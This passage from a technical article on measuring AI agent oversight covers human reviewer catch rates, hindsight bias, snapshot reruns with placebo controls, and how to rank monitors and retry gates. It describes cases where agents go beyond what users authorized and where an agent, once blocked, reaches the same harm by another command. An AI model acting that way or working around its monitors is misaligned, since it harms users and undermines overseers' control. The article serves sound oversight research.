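Research on this effect attributes it mainly to a change in how much evidence people demand before they report a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Signal detection theory separates this threshold, k, from sensitivity, d′, which measures how well someone can tell targets from other items. In its simplest form,

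catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − k) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − k),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With made-up values of d′ = 2 and k = 0, a reviewer catches 84% of harmful actions and refuses 16% of harmless ones. If k rises to 1, the same reviewer catches 50% and refuses 2%. Their skill hasn't changed, but a week of harmless prompts has taught them to expect another one. It is uncertain how far this carries over to approval prompts. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, rarity changed people's threshold only when they got feedback on their answers, and an engineer who approves a command may get little.

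In the running example, if reviewed steps are as dangerous as unreviewed ones with the same target, about 6.9% of the 2,000 steps engineers now review would end in damage without review. Reviewing all 10,000 steps would lower the share among reviewed steps to 3.8% and increase the engineers' workload, so a catch rate measured on the current 2,000 is probably too high for the proposed rule.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better review. A second group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for types of action ("allow", "ask" or "never"), which reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They mostly chose "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreach actions they were asked about. Including the actions their "never" rules blocked, they stopped only 40% of the overreach, 20 points less than the people who decided on every action. Eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire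 anyone, so this is weak evidence against fatigue, but it shows that changing the oversight rule can change the reviewer's answers to identical requests.

### Asking people who know how it ended

If an investigator shows an experienced engineer the log and asks whether they would have approved the command, hindsight bias could affect the answer, because the engineer knows that the command deleted a database. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows that it happened.

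*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), by the psychologist Fischhoff, reports the classic experiments. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Some first read a sentence stating how the event had ended, which was often false. English-speaking students who read that the British had won gave that outcome an average probability of 57%, compared with 34% among those who read no ending. In all 24 comparisons, students who read an ending rated it as more likely than those who did not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an ending also changed which details they considered important. An auditor may likewise focus on a command-line flag that nobody would have paid much attention to before the accident.

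Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the average shift was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who hadn't been told the outcome, the shift was 8.7 points. The second task is close to what an auditor does when judging what the engineer on duty would have thought.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success had 890 participants and a standardised effect of 0.60, which psychologists would consider medium-sized. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12. These studies used neutral stories about strangers, while investigators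 usually deal with accidents in their own field. *Using case vignettes*, a study of physicians judging emergency cases, found that outcome and hindsight bias affected their retrospective judgments.

The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, but it could matter a lot when the true catch rate is low. In the original experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds that people gave it. If the odds doubled in the same way for a true catch rate of 13.6%, the estimate would be about 24%.

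### Blind re-review

Radiologists have a better method for a very similar question, which is whether a breast cancer diagnosed soon after a normal screening result was already visible on the screening image. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) gave three experienced radiologists 242 screening images from such cases, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists rated each image independently, then discussed suspicious cases together. The group judged that 37 (31%) of the 119 cancer cases in the final analysis had shown signs that called for further investigation.

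The estimate depends heavily on how the analyst combines the reviewers' ratings. At least one radiologist rated 79 of the 119 images (66%) as suspicious, about twice as many as the group would have acted on. For an approval prompt that goes to one engineer, the analyst should instead use the average refusal rate of individual reviewers. The mix of images also matters. Nearly three quarters of them preceded a cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening, and radiologists who suspected this had reason to flag more.

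Adapted to an agent's log, the procedure might look like this:

1. Cut the log at the pending action and show reviewers what the proposed rule would have shown them, in the same interface. Leave out everything that came later, including the name of the incident. If the whole team has heard about it, use outside reviewers with similar experience.
2. Put the failed action at a random position in a queue of harmless actions from the same kind of work. Keep failed actions about as rare as they would be in practice, which usually means one per reviewer and a long queue.
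3. Set the same time limit as in real use, and give reviewers the kind of work they would otherwise be doing.
4. Have several reviewers decide independently, without discussion unless the proposed rule includes one.
5. Count the refusals of the failed action, and separately the refusals of harmless ones, which are part of the rule's cost.

Using a single reviewer would be risky because people disagree about what is dangerous. When Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions while playing different reviewers, the pragmatic reviewer marked 87 as safe and the cautious one marked 45. Human reviewers may differ by more or less than this.

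With few reviewers, the result needs a wide interval. If a share p of n reviewers refuse the action, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 3 out of 20 refuse, the estimate is 15% and the interval runs from 5% to 36%. With 30 out of 200, it narrows to between 11% and 21%.

This formula assumes independent decisions. But an operator who wants an average over many failures will have several people judge each action, and their answers about the same action tend to agree. With m reviewers per action and a correlation ρ between their answers, the effective number of decisions is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Twenty reviewers for each of ten actions make 200 decisions, but with ρ = 0.2, roughly the value that Yan's data imply, these are equivalent to only about 42 independent ones. Adding actions then helps much more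 than adding reviewers.

Reviewers will probably pay more attention in an exercise than on an ordinary working day, so the result is likely to overstate how often they would stop the action. Still, the 1,053 testers also knew they were being evaluated, and knowing this didn't help them much.

### From the catch rate to the prevention rate

To see what these catch rates imply, take the 240 unreviewed failures in the running example. Suppose that each harmful command would have reached an engineer in time, so that the first factor is 1, and that 80% of refusals end without harm. With the testers' average catch rate,

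prevention rate = 1 × 0.136 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11,

so review would have averted about 26 of the 240 failures. With the 5% catch rate from late in a session, the prevention rate is 0.04 and review averts about 10. The company's overall failure rate would fall from 2.6% to 2.3% in the first case and to 2.5% in the second, before counting any failures that wrong refusals cause. If a quarter of the harmful commands ran in sessions with prompts switched off, the two prevention rates would drop further, to about 8% and 3%.

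The 0.8 is an assumption, but it has little effect at these catch rates. Even if harm never followed a refusal, the prevention rate would rise only from 11% to 13.6%. What the agent does after a refusal matters far more when the reviewer or monitor catches most harmful actions.

The calculation can also be used to check the company's log. Production steps failed 10% of the time without review and 1.25% with it, so review prevented 87.5% of failures if it was the only difference. But if 80% of refusals end without harm, as assumed, even an engineer who refused every harmful command would prevent only 80% of failures. Either the agent causes harm after a refusal less often than assumed, or the reviewed production steps were safer to begin with.

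## Rerunning the episode from a saved state

After a refusal, an agent may give up, find a safe route, or do the same damage with a different command. The calculation above assumed that 80% of refusals end without harm. To estimate that percentage with a snapshot rerun, an investigator restores the environment and the agent's context to the logged step, refuses the action and lets the agent carry on. Reruns also supply the "continue" term, which replay up to the first deviation does not determine.

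### How a rerun works

The first step is to restore the environment. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' sandboxes, divides a sandbox's state into its files and the memory of its running programs. If only the files are restored, any program still running will act on files that have changed since it last used them. Restoring is easier when nothing runs between actions, and *TenonAgent* (2026) gives conditions under which saved files are enough: each action runs as a fresh process and ends completely, no later action needs a background server, an open connection or an interactive session, and everything that has to last is in designated folders. A coding agent that starts a test server and leaves it running breaks these conditions.

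If nobody saved a snapshot, the investigator can start from the beginning and repeat the logged actions. Canale and Soulis do this in their simulated shop and check that every result matches the log byte for byte before they change anything. Replay is less reliable with graphical interfaces. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), agents operated ordinary computer programs, and interface timing sometimes made the replay diverge from the log. The experimenters tried each replay up to three times and dropped the cases that still failed. An auditor who does the same should report how many episodes were dropped, since they may differ from the rest.

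The agent's context includes its messages and its remaining budget of steps and tokens. Deleting the later messages is not enough to restore an earlier state. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deleting them does not undo file writes or requests already sent. It also cites an audit in which data left on the model's server from an abandoned branch changed the agent's decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the deleted text was no longer in the request.

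Next, someone has to verify the restoration by continuing the episode without changes and comparing the result with the original run. Comparing restored copies only with each other can miss errors. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, restored each state five times, and let a fixed script continue from there. The five copies agreed with each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence that determines which calls fail. Restoring that position too removed every difference. In a second environment, restoring a database file had no effect and raised no error, because the program kept using a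 copy in memory.

A restored run has to match the original step for step when the question is what would have happened in one particular episode with the same random events. To estimate a failure rate, restored runs only need to fail as often as live ones would. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, the final grade was the same in every comparison, even when the tool failures came at different points.

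The investigator should then apply the intervention that the proposed rule prescribes. For a retry gate, the agent should get the gate's actual refusal message, and the gate should stay active for the rest of the run. Finally, the investigator runs the same model from this point several times with the same settings, because the model's choices vary from run to run.

### The need for a control

Suppose refusing a certain command makes no difference, and 30% of the episodes that reach it end in damage either way. An investigator takes the failed episodes, refuses the command in each and lets the agent continue. About 70% of the reruns end without damage, but only because the agent's behavior varies by chance from run to run.

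A rerun can turn out differently even when nobody intervenes. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs in which teams of agents worked on web tasks. Without any intervention, the original failure came back in only 68% of complete reruns, and in 81% of reruns that rebuilt the earlier steps from logged results and repeated only the rest. Most of the complete reruns that avoided the original failure must still have failed in some other way, because complete reruns solved at most 6.9% of the failed tasks within three attempts. An investigator should therefore count good outcomes, not just check that the original mistake is gone.

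Canale and Soulis control for second draws with a paired placebo. They restore the same step twice over, once with the replacement action and once with the agent's own original action, and let the agent continue k times from each. Let S be 1 if a continuation completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. With t for the step, a for the original action and a′ for the replacement, the estimated effect is

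effect(t, a′) = (1/k) × Σ Sⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) × Σ Sⱼ(t, a),

where both sums run over the continuations j = 1 to k. The second term is the placebo. It contains the agent's chance of recovering without help, along with anything that the restart itself does. Canale and Soulis use k = 5.

In one of their episodes, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued the refunds but failed the final check because the e-mail to the customer was missing or incomplete. Seven of the models that diagnosed this failure replaced the e-mail at step 43 with one of their own, and all five continuations succeeded. With the original e-mail, one of five succeeded, so the effect was 80 percentage points. Another model instead changed the amount of the last refund, at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, whereas the agent recovered by itself in three of five when it repeated its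 original refund, so the effect was −60 points.

Five continuations are too few to settle a single case like this. Each success rate can only move in steps of 20 points, and the standard error of their difference can be as high as

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.32,

or 32 points. Averages over many failures are far more stable. When Canale and Soulis recalculated the scores with one continuation per case instead of five, a model's average moved by only 3.2 points.

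### Finding the mistake afterwards and preventing it live

Canale and Soulis used this method to compare two abilities on the same 62 failures, all from small models. They included only repeatable failures, meaning that the agent failed the task in at least two of three fresh attempts and succeeded in at most one of five placebo runs started from its first irreversible action.

In the first test, 13 models received each failed run in full, along with the fact that it had failed, and each proposed one replacement action at any step. Grok 4.7 had the largest average effect, +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), but the differences between the models were too small to establish a ranking. There were five failures that no model repaired. As a baseline, Canale and Soulis restarted the runs at a random step with the agent's original action. These restarts succeeded 27.7% of the time, which would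 have looked like repair without the placebo control. The placebo did just as well, so the measured effect of the restarts was −0.6 points.

In the second test, five models supervised 87 recorded runs, the 62 failures and 25 successes, under the one-intervention rule described earlier. Four of the five had also taken the first test, so their effects on the 62 failures can be compared directly:

| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference |
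|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the drop for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant (95% interval −23 to −5). This model intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 successful ones. But its interventions in failing runs tended to come early, and 81% of them made the agent read a document or an order, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. The agent could read the document and still make the mistake later.

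An expert who can name the action that would have saved a run has therefore not shown that an overseer would have chosen it in time. The size of this gap is uncertain, since it appeared clearly in one model out of four. It is also not direct evidence about people, because all the overseers in this study were models. Runs averaged 17 checkpoints, and a person judging each one would probably tire, unlike a model.

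The selection of failures also limits how widely the results apply. Canale and Soulis left out failures that the agent often avoided on a second try, and 41 of the 62 they kept came from a single small model in one simulated business. An operator's log will contain more failures caused by bad luck and perhaps fewer mistakes that one action can fix. To study human oversight with this method, an investigator could show engineers the logged action, as in the blind re-review described earlier, then rerun the episode with whatever they decided.

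### Choosing the step

The oversight rule usually determines where to intervene, because it specifies which actions the overseer sees. But sometimes an auditor wants to know at which step an intervention could still have helped. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents software that tries interventions at one step after another. It can redraw the agent's decision at a step, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. The most basic intervention is redrawing, in which the same model decides again in the same situation. The change in outcomes measures how much depended on that decision.

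Redrawing one step also redraws all the later ones, which makes the results easy to misread. For example, an agent might look up an order, decide whether to pay a refund, and then pay it. If the decision goes wrong half the time, redrawing it prevents the wrong refund in half of the reruns. Redrawing the lookup has the same effect, because the agent then has to decide again. Redrawing the payment changes nothing, because the agent has already decided. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, in this case the decision.

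The point of commitment is the last step at which the agent might have corrected itself, but a gate could still have refused the payment one step later. The step the rule identifies also depends on how many continuations one runs, because a small effect at a later step may go unnoticed in a small sample.

Some failures need two mistakes. If someone keeps the first mistake and redraws the second step, the second step looks responsible for nearly everything, and the same is true the other way round. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which come from game theory and average a step's contribution over the possible orders in which one could fix the steps in place. Let v(A) be the probability of failure when the steps in A keep their logged actions and the agent redraws the others. With two steps, the share of step 1 is

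φ₁ = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

In Shah's test model, a redrawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, and the run fails only if both steps go wrong. So v(∅) = 0.09, v({1}) = v({2}) = 0.3 and v({1, 2}) = 1, and each step's share is ½ × 0.21 + ½ × 0.70 = 0.455. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that had no influence.

A Shapley share of 0.455 measures a step's portion of the blame for the failure, not the probability that oversight would have prevented it. An overseer who made the agent reconsider just one of the two steps would lower the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, and one who reliably corrected that step would lower it to zero. An auditor judging an oversight rule should therefore rerun the intervention that the rule would make. Shah has validated the method only on artificial models with known answers,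 and leaves out tools with real side effects.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) count a step as responsible if any of three replacements turns failure into success. They report repairs for 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs, but use no placebo. If a run had a 10% chance of succeeding on any retry, at least one of three retries would succeed 27% of the time without any useful correction. In three of their four benchmarks, they also had a model predict the outcome of the changed run instead of rerunning it.

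### Rerunning every episode that a gate would block

The placebo is needed mainly because investigators start from episodes that failed. An operator who wants an overall failure rate can avoid this selection bias by rerunning every episode in which the proposed gate would have refused something, including those that went well. The operator can then compare the reruns with the logged outcomes of the same episodes, provided that restored runs behave like live ones.

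Zhao and colleagues reran episodes from saved states for the two retry gates that they couldn't judge from the log. While recording the 7,200 episodes, they had saved the sandbox before every step whose risk score passed a low threshold, which wasn't tied to any particular gate. This produced 16,456 snapshots, which took about three seconds each and 61 MB per episode. For each gate, they restored the sandbox to the first step that the gate would have blocked, refused the action, and let the agent continue with the gate in force. Gate 1 required 1,032 continuations and the stricter gate 2 required 2,929.

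The prediction for gate 2 is a simple sum. Among the episodes that the gate would never have interrupted, 387 were harmful. In another 23, the first block came at the last step, after the harm. The reruns added 730 harmful episodes, which gives

(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 ≈ 0.158.

Zhao and colleagues finalized both predictions before they looked at the live runs. They predicted a harm probability of 0.279 for gate 1 and 0.158 for gate 2, and the live figures were 0.288 and 0.165. Both differences were within the margin of 0.015, and the reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests.

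The reruns used 15% as many agent calls as the live test of both gates, or 66% if the calls that produced the log are included. The live test was also larger than necessary, and a smaller one that usually reached both decisions would have used about twice as many calls as the reruns. Reruns therefore save the most calls for a company that already has a log with snapshots and wants to compare several gates.

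In the running example, a retry gate on unreviewed production commands would interrupt 800 episodes, and the log put the resulting overall failure rate anywhere between 1.8% and 9.8%. Suppose the company has snapshots, refuses the production command in all 800 episodes, and finds that 24 reruns (3%) end in damage. Adding the 180 failures that the gate would not affect gives

(180 + 24) / 10,000 = 2.04%.

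The Wilson interval for 24 out of 800 runs is 2.0% to 4.4%, which would put the overall rate between about 2.0% and 2.2%. Even a random sample of 200 reruns with 6 failures would narrow the range to between 1.9% and 2.3%. These intervals cover only the sampling error in the reruns and are valid only if the saved state is restored perfectly.

### How much restoration error is too much

More reruns reduce sampling error, but they don't correct for a restoration that changes how the agent behaves. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses reruns to train coding agents, notes that averaging over more samples generally can't remove a systematic shift caused by imperfect replay. Zhao and colleagues compared reruns of retry gates with live runs four times across their test settings, and the live harm probability was higher each time, by 0.001 to 0.008. These differences may be due to chance,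 but if they come from a restoration error, running more continuations would not remove them.

They also work out when such errors make approval impossible. Let m be the share of episodes that the log leaves open, and let γ be the most by which restoration can change the probability of any outcome in one of them. The estimated harm probability can then be wrong by up to mγ. Let ζ be the gap between the gate's true harm probability and the highest one that the company accepts. If

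mγ ≥ ζ,

then an unsafe gate could produce the same reruns as the safe one. Any test based on those reruns would approve the safe gate no more often than it might approve an unsafe one, regardless of the number of reruns.

Suppose the company in the example accepts a failure rate of at most 2.5% and the true rate with the gate is 2.04%. The gap is 0.46 percentage points and m is 0.08, so certification becomes impossible once γ reaches 0.0046/0.08, or about 5.8 percentage points.

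Smaller errors make certification more expensive. If p is the harm probability in the open episodes, a test needs on average at least

kl(1 − β, α) / kl(p, p + ζ/m − γ)

reruns, where α is the largest acceptable chance of approving an unsafe gate, β is the largest acceptable chance of failing to approve this safe one, and kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y)). With p = 0.03 and both chances at 5%, the minimum is about 98 reruns if restoration is perfect and about 316 if it can be off by 3 points. At 5 points it is about 3,170, and the company has only 800 episodes to rerun. The formula assumes that episodes are independent, that the open ones all have the same harm probability, and that the company knows the rest of the log's contribution exactly.

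In practice, nobody knows γ. A comparison with live runs measures the average error, but errors in opposite directions can cancel, so a close match doesn't prove that every restoration was good. Zhao and colleagues checked the restored sandbox only by comparing its files, and an earlier version of their procedure had failed all ten checks at later steps. A company should therefore state the restoration error it allows for and add m times that error to the estimated failure rate.

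### What a rerun cannot bring back

Sometimes the incident destroys the state an investigator would need. PocketOS lost its production database and its volume-level backups, so a rerun would have required a copy kept elsewhere.

Even a complete snapshot covers only the company's own systems. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists remote services, payment systems and mailboxes among the things that restoring an agent does not reset. If an agent has sent a payment, restoring its sandbox does not return the money, and a rerun connected to the real service might pay a second time. The usual solution is to connect the rerun to a simulated service, but the result then depends on whether the simulation returns the same errors, delays and replies as the real service would have.

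Websites cause a similar problem because they change. Luan and colleagues use recorded responses up to the point of intervention and live tools after it, so someone must reset or isolate any outside state that matters. If the incident happened six months ago, a page the agent would have visited after a refusal may have disappeared, or may now contain a warning added because of the incident.

People are even harder to return to their earlier state. After a refusal, many agents ask the user what to do, but by the time of a rerun, the user knows how the episode turned out. In Zhao and colleagues' airline experiment, a model played the customer, which made reruns possible but left open whether real customers would have reacted the same way.

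The agent itself may also have changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of four comparable calls gave the same output again. A model on their own server reproduced its output in all 34 calls. Such variation is tolerable when the goal is to estimate a failure rate, as long as the hosted model still behaves the same way on average. But providers change and retire models, and Canale and Soulis note that only models with downloadable weights can be kept fixed. Once the original model is gone, a rerun with its successor estimates how a different agent would have responded to the refusal.

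## Comparing monitors by what their interventions change

Evaluators can compare two monitors by running both over an old log and counting the actions each would have blocked, which takes less work than rerunning episodes. If someone has labelled the logged actions as harmful or harmless, this gives each monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it blocks). It doesn't give the prevention rate, because the log doesn't show what the agent would have done after a block.

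### What a log-based score measures

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports scores of this kind for the classifier behind auto mode. In a set of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It let through 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized.

A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about 9 misses, so the 95% Wilson interval runs from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample omits overreach that nobody noticed. If actions that slip past people also tend to slip past the classifier, the true miss rate is higher. In the tester experiment, people caught few of the commands that the classifier missed, which suggests that the two do overlap. Anthropic also used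 the 52 actions to tune the classifier and to decide what information it should see, and a monitor usually does better on the cases used to tune it than on new ones.

Other test sets give other miss rates, such as the 11% in the tester experiment. Anthropic reports that improvements lowered the monitor's miss rate from 12% to 7% on synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to defeat it. A buyer therefore can't rank two monitors by the miss rates their vendors publish, and has to run both on the same actions. Those actions also need labels. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for business agents, notes that neither the block rate in production nor the rate at which an old and a new policy disagree is an error rate.

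Even with the same labelled actions, the scores may not show which monitor is better. Anthropic's classifier consists of a fast filter and a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. After each block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path instead of working around the block. The filter's extra catches prevent harm only if the agent follows that instruction. Its extra false alarms also bring a session to auto mode's limit of 20 blocks sooner, after about 235 harmless calls on average instead of about 5,000. If no user is there to take over at that point, the program ends the session.

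For a stopping gate, replay and a declared stop value can turn these scores into a prevention rate. The difficulty is with retry gates.

### Two agents with the same log

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that the missing information can matter, using two agents that take two actions each. The monitor gives every action the same score. The first action is harmful with probability q, and if it runs, the second action is always harmless. The agents differ only in how they react when a gate blocks the first action:

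- Agent A proposes a harmless action.
- Agent B proposes a new harmful action with probability p.

A log recorded without a gate contains no blocks, so the two agents' logs look the same. The monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate are also the same for both agents at any threshold.

If an operator will accept no harm at all, the gate has to block every first action, because the score doesn't separate harmful from harmless actions. This is enough for agent A, and the gate blocks 1 − q harmless actions per episode on average. For agent B, the gate has to block the second action as well, which raises the average to (1 − q) + (1 − p). With q = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the gate blocks an average of 0.9 harmless actions per episode for A and 1.4 for B.

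A gate that blocks the first action and lets the second one run would change the same two agents' failure rates in opposite directions. Without the gate, 10% of each agent's episodes end in harm. With it, none of A's episodes do, but 50% of B's do. An analyst who has only the log and the scores can't tell which effect the gate would have.

Ray concludes that no estimator based only on ungated logs and monitor scores can give the right answer for both agents, however many episodes it uses. The constant score simplifies the algebra, but the problem remains for any monitor that sometimes makes mistakes. An operator may have good reasons to think that a real agent behaves more like A than B, but those reasons have to come from other evidence, such as reruns or a log in which a gate blocked some actions.

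### Accurate alarms and worse results

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small monitor to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94, meaning it gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time (guessing would score 0.5). When the monitor predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On a question-answering test, this lowered one agent's success rate by at least about 26 percentage points and another's by 0 to 4 points. The study measured failed tasks rather than damage, but the same effect could occur with a retry gate.

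Vasudev and colleagues split the effect into two parts. Let p be the failure rate without the monitor, r the share of those failures that become successes with it, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, p was 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56, so the formula gives a gain of roughly 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best variant gained 2.8 points. For an agent that fails only half of its tasks, the same r and d would mean a loss of 22 points.

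An agent's results also vary by chance from run to run, so d includes successes that were lost by chance as well as those the intervention ruined. These chance changes inflate both r and d, but they cancel out on average in the formula.

The monitor's accuracy had surprisingly little effect on how many questions the agent answered. One agent answered 57% of the questions without a monitor and 51% with one, although the monitor's AUROC for this agent was 0.98. When the system intervened equally often without using the monitor's scores, the agent answered 49%. With only 100 questions, the difference between 51% and 49% could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the losses came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that would have succeeded immediately.

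A monitor can also get a high AUROC by recognizing difficult tasks, as *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) shows with a made-up example. An agent solves 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and there are equally many of each. A monitor that flags every hard task and no easy ones has an AUROC of 0.90 without observing the agent's actions. Hard tasks account for 90% of the failures, but a retry fixes only 10% of those. A retry would fix 90% of the failures on easy tasks, but the monitor doesn't flag them.

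Something similar seems to happen with real coding agents. Shi and Assunção studied 2,840 runs, from seven models, that were still going after 20 steps. A difficulty score based only on how often other models failed the same task had an AUROC of 0.92. Monitors that read the agent's steps reached about 0.62, and adding them to the difficulty score and the model's identity did not measurably improve the prediction. These monitors were fairly simple, so a stronger one might do better. A monitor for harmful commands could look accurate in the same way if it gave every production command a high score, whether or not refusing the command would help.

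### The advantage of intervening

What an overseer needs to know is how much better things would go with an intervention than without it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the advantage of an intervention as

τ(h) = Q(intervene, h) − Q(continue, h).

Here h is the episode so far, and Q is the expected utility of a choice, meaning the average value of the episode's outcome, including any downsides. If the only options are intervening and continuing, intervening is better when τ is positive.

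For a gate that refuses a command, let L be the cost of harm and c the cost of the refusal in delay and lost work. Then

advantage = L × [P(harm if the command runs) − P(harm after a refusal)] − c.

Suppose two commands each lead to harm 10% of the time if they run, and c is 2% of L. If the monitor refuses the first command, the agent causes harm in 1% of cases, so the advantage of refusing is 0.07L. If it refuses the second, the agent causes harm by another route in 9% of cases, so the advantage is −0.01L. A perfectly accurate failure score is 0.10 for both commands, so a monitor that applies a threshold to that score cannot refuse the first and allow the second.

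Zhang and colleagues measured both terms by rerunning each option from the same step. Most of their tests used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each chosen step, a small agent could continue, hand the task to an expert planner built into the environment, or quit. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with small penalties for each step and for a handover.

They then trained monitors that received the same information about the episode and used the same kind of model, but learned to predict different things. They measured each monitor's regret, the average utility lost by not choosing the option that turned out best.

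| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
| Whether handing over succeeds | 0.124 |
| Utility of handing over | 0.094 |
| Utility of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 |

Replacing the failure label with the utility of handing over lowered regret from 0.513 to 0.094 (95% interval for the reduction, 0.34 to 0.50). Using the advantage instead gave slightly higher regret, because the difference between two options' utilities doesn't indicate whether both are worse than quitting. The monitor in the last row predicted both utilities and could compare each with zero, the utility of quitting, but it also used a different decision rule.

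The failure label did so badly because a high failure score didn't indicate whether to hand over or quit. Above a score of 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46% of states and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed together along the whole range. Where quitting was best, even the expert usually couldn't rescue the task.

A common response to a bad risk score is to recalibrate it, so that about 70% of the cases with a score of 0.7 really do fail. This can't separate the two kinds of states. Recalibration normally applies an increasing function T to the score g, and

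T(g(h)) > T(t) exactly when g(h) > t.

When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's own confidence score, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318. Any set of cases that a threshold on the recalibrated score can select could already be selected with some threshold on the original score. Calibration helps someone weigh the probability of failure against a known cost, but they still need the probability of failure after intervening.

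The benefit also appeared in live runs. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over instead of the expert planner, a controller that used predicted failure handed over in 48% of episodes and succeeded in 37%. A second controller, trained on intervention outcomes, handed over in 35% and succeeded in 45%. Handing over every episode led to success in 40%. Both controllers could also quit, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from quitting at better times. The second controller's average utility was 0.020, barely above the −0.010 for quitting at the first opportunity.

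ALFWorld is a favorable case because the expert can rescue many episodes that are going badly but can do nothing for others. A controller that read the episode's features directly reduced regret by 0.40 there compared with failure-based decisions, but only by 0.08 in simulated science tasks and by 0.02 to 0.03 on two reasoning tests, where the intervention was the same model checking its own answer. A better rule for choosing when to intervene can't help much if the intervention changes almost nothing, or if it always works, since the failure score is then already good enough. Refusals of dangerous commands probably fall between these extremes, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test them.

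### When one good intervention becomes many

Even a monitor trained on the right comparison can make an agent worse if it intervenes too often. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent uses tools and talks to a user. At 1,036 decision points, they tried each permitted kind of action, such as asking the user, searching, or making an irreversible change. After that one turn, the original agent finished the task. They used the results to train a controller that tells the agent which kind of action to take next.

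When the controller intervened throughout the episode, at 93% of decision points, it lowered the agent's benchmark score by 0.071. Liu and colleagues then added a rule that permanently returns control to the agent once the controller has made the same choice three times in a row. With this rule, the controller intervened at 23% of decision points and raised the score by 0.034 compared with the agent alone.

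A likely reason is that the training data show the effect of one intervention followed by the agent's normal behavior, whereas a controller that keeps intervening creates situations the data don't cover. But the controller's choices may matter less than how often it intervenes, because Liu and colleagues couldn't show that it did better than a fixed schedule with a similar number of interventions.

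Despite the higher score, unauthorized irreversible actions became more common in the evaluations for which Liu and colleagues report them. An operator worried about a production database would have preferred no controller. Comparisons of monitors should therefore count damage separately from unfinished tasks.

Individual reruns can be unreliable too. When Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Zhang and colleagues found less variation in ALFWorld, where averaging five repetitions changed the best option in only 3 of 72 states. Because the variation differs so much between environments, a ranking of monitors should use averages over many episodes.

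### Ranking two monitors with a log and some reruns

A company that has a log and saved states can rank two monitors for a retry gate as follows.

1. Fix each monitor's threshold and the refusal message, and decide what damage, unfinished work and delay cost before looking at any results.
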